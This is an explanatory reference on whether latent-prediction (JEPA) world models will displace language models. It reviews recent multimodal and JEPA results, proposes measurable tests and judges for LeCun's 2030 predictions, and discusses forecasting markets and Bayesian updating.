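Most multimodal models start from a trained language model, which makes it hard to tell what they learned from images. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training models from scratch on text, video, captioned images and video with records of actions. The group, from Meta and New York University, includes LeCun. Their models predict the next word for text and turn noise into a representation of the next frame for images. That representation comes from SigLIP 2, a frozen encoder that had learned from captions, so the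 visual side didn't start entirely from scratch.

Adding video did not worsen the model's predictions of ordinary text and may have improved them slightly. Adding captioned images worsened them slightly, probably because captions differ from other writing.

To test world modelling, Tong and colleagues gave a model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as ordinary text, and trained it to predict the resulting view. A planner then compared 120 candidate routes over eight steps. Adding 50 billion tokens of general video to 50 billion tokens of navigation data improved planning more than doubling the navigation data did. In another experiment, with 200 billion tokens in total, performance stopped improving once navigation data made up about 1% of the mix.

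The model also responded to instructions that were not among the actions it was trained on, such as "get out of the shadow!" This is a world model by the definition used here, and Tong and colleagues describe the ability as emerging from general training. That is reasonable if they mean that most of the knowledge came from other data, but the navigation data, at 1% of the mix, still amounted to 2 billion tokens. Moving a camera through a scene is also easier to predict than handling objects, and the plans were only eight steps long.

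The result supports the scaling camp, because one model acquired the ability without any special architecture for actions. It also supports LeCun's view of representations. Models that generated SigLIP 2's representations did better than models that used compressed pixels, both at producing images and at answering questions about them. Models that used raw pixels were worse at producing images but not far behind on questions.

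Vision needed more data than language. Tong and colleagues trained models of many sizes and estimated how best to divide a growing compute budget between parameters and data. The best amount of data grew as compute to the power 0.53 for language and 0.63 for vision. The table shows what this implies for a hundredfold increase in compute.

| With 100 times the compute | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|
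| Language | × 8.7 | × 11.5 |
| Vision | × 5.5 | × 18 |

The small difference in exponents has a large effect as models grow. By their estimate, going from one billion parameters to a trillion would increase vision's need for data, relative to language's, 51-fold. No single combination of model size and amount of training would then suit both. A mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only a few of the network's many small parts, reduced the difference by raising language's exponent to 0.59, close to vision's 0.64. The 51-fold figure is a long extrapolation, because the models tested had far fewer than a trillion parameters.

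### Predicting the meaning of text

Some researchers now apply LeCun's idea to language itself. In LLM-JEPA (September 2025), Hai Huang, LeCun and Balestriero fine-tuned language models on pairs such as a question about a database and the code that answers it. The loss has two parts:

next-token loss + λ × distance between P(E(question)) and E(code),

where E is the language model's own representation, P predicts one representation from the other, and λ sets the weight of the second part. The models became more accurate than with next-token training alone. Keeping the next-token loss also protects against the failure described in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, because a model that must still choose between "benign" and "malignant" can't merge them. But the method needs two versions of the same content, which most text doesn't have.

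VL-JEPA, published in December 2025 by Delong Chen and colleagues, including LeCun, receives a video and a question and predicts a representation of the answer instead of generating words. A separate decoder turns the representation into text only when needed. "The lamp went out" and "it's dark now" share no words but have similar representations, so the model doesn't have to learn which phrasing was used. In a comparison using the same image encoder and data, VL-JEPA did better than a model that generated words, even though it had half as many trainable parameters.

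In *Learning Graph Representations via Predictive Language Supervision*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on graphs, networks of linked items such as papers that cite one another. They compared three ways of learning from a written description of each graph.

| What training does | Classify items (accuracy) | Predict links (AUC) | Classify molecules (AUC) | Match graphs to text (accuracy) |
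|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the description's words | 25.6% | 67.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |
| Matches graph and description | 56.0% | 71.9% | 51.8% | 75.1% |
| Predicts the description's representation | 59.6% | 75.7% | 54.3% | 67.4% |

AUC is the chance that a method ranks a true case above a false one, so random guessing scores 50%. Predicting representations came first on three of the four tests and took about a third as much computation per training update as predicting words. Its advantage over predicting words is probably exaggerated, because the word-predicting model did worse than guessing on molecules, which suggests it was a weak baseline. The lead over matching is smaller but more believable. Kim and colleagues also tried a much smaller predictor, with about as many trainable parameters as the matching method, and it kept most of that lead.

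These models still depend on the training method they are supposed to improve on, because VL-JEPA and Kim's model both build their predictors from layers of Llama 3.2, which learned by predicting words. If such systems replace today's chatbots by 2030, LeCun could say that language models had lost their central place, but his critics could reply that the new systems were built from parts of a language model.

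## Observations that would confirm or refute the predictions

LeCun and his critics would have to agree on a measure, a deadline and a judge before anyone knows the results, so that both sides can't claim success whatever happens. They would also need a rule for how to count systems that combine their methods.

### Scoring the Davos prediction

In the World Economic Forum transcript of his Davos remarks, LeCun first predicts without qualification that a new paradigm will emerge within three to five years, but later adds the condition "if the plan that we're working on succeeds". The conditional version can't be refuted, because if no new paradigm has emerged by 2030, he can say that the plan didn't succeed. It is fairer to score the unconditional version, along with what he implied about performance and said about language models.

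| Claim | Measure, by 31 January 2030 | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| A new architecture appears | One system that outsiders can run learns mainly by predicting representations, and passes a test of each of the four abilities LeCun listed | Three researchers, one chosen by each camp |
| It outperforms | It beats the best language-model system of the same month on an established benchmark, by more than the margin of error | The benchmark's organisers |
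| Language models stop being the central component | They are central to fewer than five of the 20 most used AI systems | An auditor with access to the systems |

The four abilities are understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and complex planning. LeCun said that language models are capable of none of them. A narrow robot planner like V-JEPA 2-AC, which appeared in 2025, doesn't fulfil the first claim because one system must have all four. The measure for the third claim is lenient compared with his statement that nobody in their right mind would still use language models this way. He could easily be right about the first claim and wrong about the third, so each needs its own score.

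FutureSearch, a forecasting company, already tracks a version of the second claim. Its *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gave a 21% chance that AMI Labs would beat the leading language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. By mid-November 2026, it had lowered this to 15%. In October, a JEPA with 109 million parameters had beaten Qwen2.5-72B, a far larger language model, but the result didn't count because the test used a custom measure, Qwen2.5-72B wasn't a frontier model, and the paper looked like academic work rather than an official AMI release.

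These strict criteria make the question easy to resolve but a poor test of LeCun's claim. A JEPA from Meta or Google wouldn't count even if it won. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models and language models complementary, so the company may never enter such a comparison. FutureSearch also expects AMI's first public release around March 2028, after FutureSearch's own deadline. A better question would accept any developer's system and let outsiders run the comparison.

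### A rule for hybrid systems

Both sides could claim a household robot that takes orders through a language model and plans its movements with a JEPA as evidence for their predictions. One could classify such a system by how much of the work each part does. *Will the first AGI be a transformer?*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, classifies network designs this way. A model counts as a transformer if attention layers do most of the mixing of information between different parts of its input. This criterion is clear and easy to check, but a small component can matter more than a large one, since a robot might need its JEPA to avoid dropping plates even if the JEPA does only 5% of the computation.

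A replacement test would measure each component's importance more directly. Engineers would swap each component for the best available rival of a different kind, with the same training data and compute, and test the robot again. A component would count as central if replacing it lowered the robot's success rate by at least 20 percentage points and by at least twice as much as replacing any other component. If no component met both conditions, the system would count as a hybrid and support neither side's prediction.

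Suppose the robot completes 80% of its tasks. It completes 45% with a video generator in place of the JEPA, and 70% with a simpler program in place of the language model. The losses are 35 and 10 points, so the JEPA is central and LeCun's prediction is confirmed. If the second loss were 30 points, no one's prediction would be confirmed. PILOT can't be judged this way from its published results, because its developers tested it with parts removed but not with rival parts in their place.

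Two more definitions would prevent most of the remaining disputes. "JEPA" should have its narrow meaning, so that a success for DINOv3 doesn't count as a success for JEPA. A component should count as a language model if most of its training compute, including the compute used earlier to train any parts it reuses, went into predicting words. This rule would probably make VL-JEPA's predictor a language model, because it reuses layers of Llama. The rule is harsh on LeCun, but it fits his claim that AI can do without such models.

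### What existing markets ask

Several forecasting questions are related to this dispute but would not settle it. Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a wager on whether transformers will still lead most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. V-JEPA 2 is itself a transformer, so LeCun could win the argument without affecting the bet. Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use* is closer, because it asks whether the best AI system will be recognisably a 2024-style language model. Traders put the probability at 80% for January 2027 and 52% for January 2030, but only four people have traded on it. The question would also count a diffusion model as a new architecture, although a switch to diffusion would do little to support LeCun's position.

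A question can also be easy to resolve but have no bearing on the science. One example is Manifold's *Yann LeCun's new AI startup reaches $100M+ valuation by end of 2027?* Investors valued the startup, AMI, at $3.5 billion in March 2026, before anyone could test its models.

### Six proposed tests

The thresholds and dates below are this reference's proposals, and none of the three camps has agreed to them. The expected results follow from the camps' arguments, though individual members might disagree.

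| Test | Threshold | Date | Abstract prediction | Scaling | Further ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent against pixel prediction, same data and compute | Latent leads by 5 points at the largest of three sizes, and by less at the smallest | End of 2028 | Met | Not met | No firm expectation |
| Planning distance as encoders grow | A tenfold larger encoder doubles the range to 20 steps | End of 2027 | Not met without a hierarchy | Met | Not met |
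| Physics videos made after training | 80% correct without labelled examples | End of 2028 | Met first by a latent model | Met by a large video generator | Not met by training on passive video |
| Household tasks in unseen homes | 90% of 300 attempts | End of 2029 | Met only with a latent planner | Met by a policy | Not met by a robot that can't experiment |
| Practice for a new skill | 80% success after 20 hours | End of 2029 | Met by a latent planner, not by a policy | Met by both | Met first by a robot that chooses its own practice |
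| Core of the five best household robots | Latent predictor central in three | January 2030 | Met | Not met | Not met, mostly hybrids |

Whether latent prediction beats pixel prediction may depend on what researchers measure, so either camp could win by choosing the measure. In *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control*, Kosova and Croce (2026) trained two identical video encoders, one to reconstruct pixels and one to predict latent representations with the V-JEPA objective. The pixel encoder kept much more information about the physical state and was slightly better at predicting one step ahead, but the latent encoder accumulated less error when the model had to build on its own predictions.

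The score should be the success rate of a planner built on each encoder, because planning requires both an accurate estimate of the state and stable predictions. With 2,000 simulated episodes per model, two equally good models would differ by five percentage points or more well under 1% of the time.

Researchers also have to decide what to hold equal when they compare models. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared world models at equal reconstruction quality and found that latent prediction gave the lowest perceptual error in every condition, with the largest gains when the generator took only two steps per frame. This is encouraging for latent prediction, but LeCun claims that the main advantage of JEPAs is that they can discard detail, and a model that has to reconstruct images as well as its rival can't discard much. Comparing models at equal data and compute would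 be fairer to both sides.

**Planning distance.** This test would use Alrasheed and colleagues' "plannable range", the farthest target at which a model still ranks actions reliably. The planner should keep looking five steps ahead, because when it looks all the way to the target, all five of their encoders rank the expert's actions almost perfectly against random ones, and the test couldn't distinguish them. The new test should also extend to targets at least 40 steps away, since their main test stopped at 20 and six of the 16 tasks had already reached that limit.

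Even a perfect simulator often fails at distant targets, so a larger encoder could pass only if distances between its representations became a better measure of progress. LeCun would be surprised if that happened.

To test the predictions about physics, the judges would film matched pairs of possible and impossible events after the developers had fixed their models' parameters. As in IntPhys 2, each motion would appear once as possible and once as impossible. The judges would set the number of frames and the scoring method in advance.

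Manifold's *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* gives a 24% chance that, before 2030, a robot will prepare at least 20 dishes in at least three unfamiliar kitchens with a failure rate of at most 1%. The criteria are concrete, but 20 dishes are too few to establish such a low rate. A robot that fails 5% of the time would get through 20 dishes without a mistake about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Showing a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 consecutive dishes without a failure.

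The proposed test would therefore use 300 attempts, 30 in each of ten homes, and a lower threshold of 90%. The judges should choose the homes and the chores. The Manifold market *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, which covers a broader version of this goal, stood at 49% for success before 2030.

The 20-hour limit comes from LeCun's example of a teenager learning to drive. The judges would choose the skill after pretraining, and every hour of demonstrations or practice on a robot would count, including other people's recordings of the same skill. Pretraining on ordinary video would not count, just as the teenager's earlier childhood does not.

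Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot* gives a 74% chance that such a robot will be able to learn new tasks from video and cost less than $20,000. The price limit makes this a weaker test of learning, because a robot that learned very well but cost $25,000 wouldn't count.

The judges would apply the replacement test to the five robots that did best in the unseen homes to identify the core of each. If most were hybrids, that would refute LeCun's claim, as well as any claim that language models or video generators are enough by themselves.

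### How much one result should change a belief

A reader might start by giving a 1 in 3 chance to the view that latent prediction improves faster with scale than pixel prediction, and a 2 in 3 chance to the view that they improve equally fast. Researchers might then run the comparison at matched compute and find that latent prediction meets the threshold.

Suppose this result has a 60% chance on the first view and a 15% chance on the second, where it would take luck or a flaw in the experiment. These numbers are only illustrative. The update is

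posterior odds = prior odds × (0.60 / 0.15) = (1/2) × 4 = 2,

so the reader should now give the first view a probability of 2 in 3. If latent prediction had missed the threshold, the ratio would have been 0.40 / 0.85, or about 0.47, and the probability would have fallen to 19%.

Now suppose a larger V-JEPA beats a smaller one on action recognition. Both camps expect this, so it might have a 95% chance on either view. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 2. Many announcements of new models contain results like this, which is one reason the debate has continued despite so much progress.

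Researchers can use the same numbers to compare tests before paying for them. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, measure a question's value of information as the expected fall in uncertainty once its answer is known:

value = H(p) − [q × H(p₁) + (1 − q) × H(p₀)],

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Here p is the present probability of the first view, q is the chance that the test succeeds, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities after a success and a failure. In the example q is 0.30, and the value is 0.918 − (0.30 × 0.918 + 0.70 × 0.703), or about 0.15 bits. That is about a sixth of what the reader would gain from learning the truth outright. The test that both camps expect to succeed is worth nothing.

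One result will hardly change the view of someone who starts out confident. A supporter of LeCun who gives the first view a 95% probability would still give it 90% after latent prediction missed the threshold. Four independent failures of this strength would bring them down to about even odds, but the six tests aren't fully independent.

A study of another dispute also suggests that these observations may narrow the disagreement only modestly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 spent eight weeks looking for questions, answerable by 2030, that would change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Tests of training objectives should narrow disagreement more, because they examine the disputed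 claim directly rather than a distant consequence of it.

### What can spoil a test

Unequal training is the most common problem when comparing models. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compares four encoders of similar size, about 300 million parameters each, but they had different training data and schedules. Equalising these would have meant retraining every model from scratch, which only a large lab can easily afford at several billion parameters. The compute budget should also include the trial runs used to choose settings, because otherwise the richer team can tune its model for longer.

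According to Maes and colleagues, at least five recent projects wrote their own versions of the same planning algorithm, so a better score may also come from the planner rather than the world model. Their shared platform would solve much of this problem. Because LeCun and Balestriero helped write it, researchers from the other camps should check the code and tune their own models.

Industrial secrecy is harder to deal with, because Google might have a video model that passes every test and nobody outside the company could confirm it. The simplest rule is to count only systems that an independent evaluator has run by the deadline. This rule could miss a breakthrough for a year or two, but that is better than trusting a demonstration video.

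Missing data also prevents many ordinary forecasting questions from being resolved. When Dai and colleagues examined 50 questions that their system couldn't resolve, half failed because the data they needed was unavailable. Another 32% depended on events that nobody could reliably observe, and 18% on information that arrived outside the time window. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) estimate that Metaculus annuls about 8% of its questions. At that rate, the chance of losing at least one of six tests would be 39% (1 − 0.92⁶). The risk is higher for these experiments because somebody has to pay for them, so each test needs a named organiser and a fallback.

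Bosse and colleagues' automated system resolved about 5% of questions incorrectly. That error rate is tolerable for 1,500 questions about the news, but with only six tests, people should check each result.

Benchmarks leak into training data once they are online, especially when developers train on billions of web pages and videos. Filming new events for the test prevents this only in the first round. A developer who can submit many versions of a model can learn what scores well on the hidden test, so each team should get one attempt per round.

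Definitions can be a problem even when questions use the same words. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* gives transformers a 64% chance in the Rush–Frankle wager, while Metaculus gives 98% on a nearly identical question. The forecasts may date from different times, but Manifold's traders also had to consider whether hybrids and mixtures of experts count. Dai and colleagues found that pairs of near-paraphrased questions used the same numerical threshold only 16% of the time.

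The predictions also need a rule for ties. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* resolves in favor of transformers if the result is too close to call, because no rival would have clearly surpassed them. The same rule would suit LeCun's second claim, since he predicted better systems and a tie would not show that.

The camps could publish their tests, thresholds and analysis plans before training any models. ECCV's *E.T.* (2026), a workshop on the theory of representation learning, is a suitable venue because it asks for pre-registered, peer-reviewed papers. Reviewers could then object to an unfair comparison while it could still be changed.

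### What a survey should ask

A survey of self-supervised learning researchers would show whether LeCun's view is common among the people who train these models. It should invite everyone who has published on the subject in the past three years, report how many answered, and record whether each respondent works for a company with a stake in one method. Unlike the AAAI survey, it should ask about the training objective separately from AGI.

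The most useful questions would ask for probabilities:

- How likely is each of the six tests to meet its threshold by its date?
- How likely is it that latent prediction will be the main way of training robots' world models in 2030?
- What would that second probability become if latent prediction won the matched comparison, and what if it lost?
- Which result, possible by 2028, would change your mind most?

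The answers about winning and losing would show which tests are worth running. A few interviews beforehand would probably improve the questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 24 experts and forecasters about what would change their minds on AI risk. The resulting questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones on forecasting platforms, though only eight forecasters rated them. In the adversarial collaboration, the questions that mattered most to one group mostly differed from those that mattered to the other, so the interviews should include all three camps.

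The survey should also ask people what they expect to happen, not what they think their colleagues will say. A good model for repeating the survey would be the three-year panel of AI experts described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. In one early question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the best match for reality. That is different from the probability of each scenario, and the institute revised its report after critics pointed out the confusion. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, also from the institute, describes a later wave in which the panel considered which factors would enable or block AGI. Adding the choice of training objective to such a wave would be a cheap way to start.
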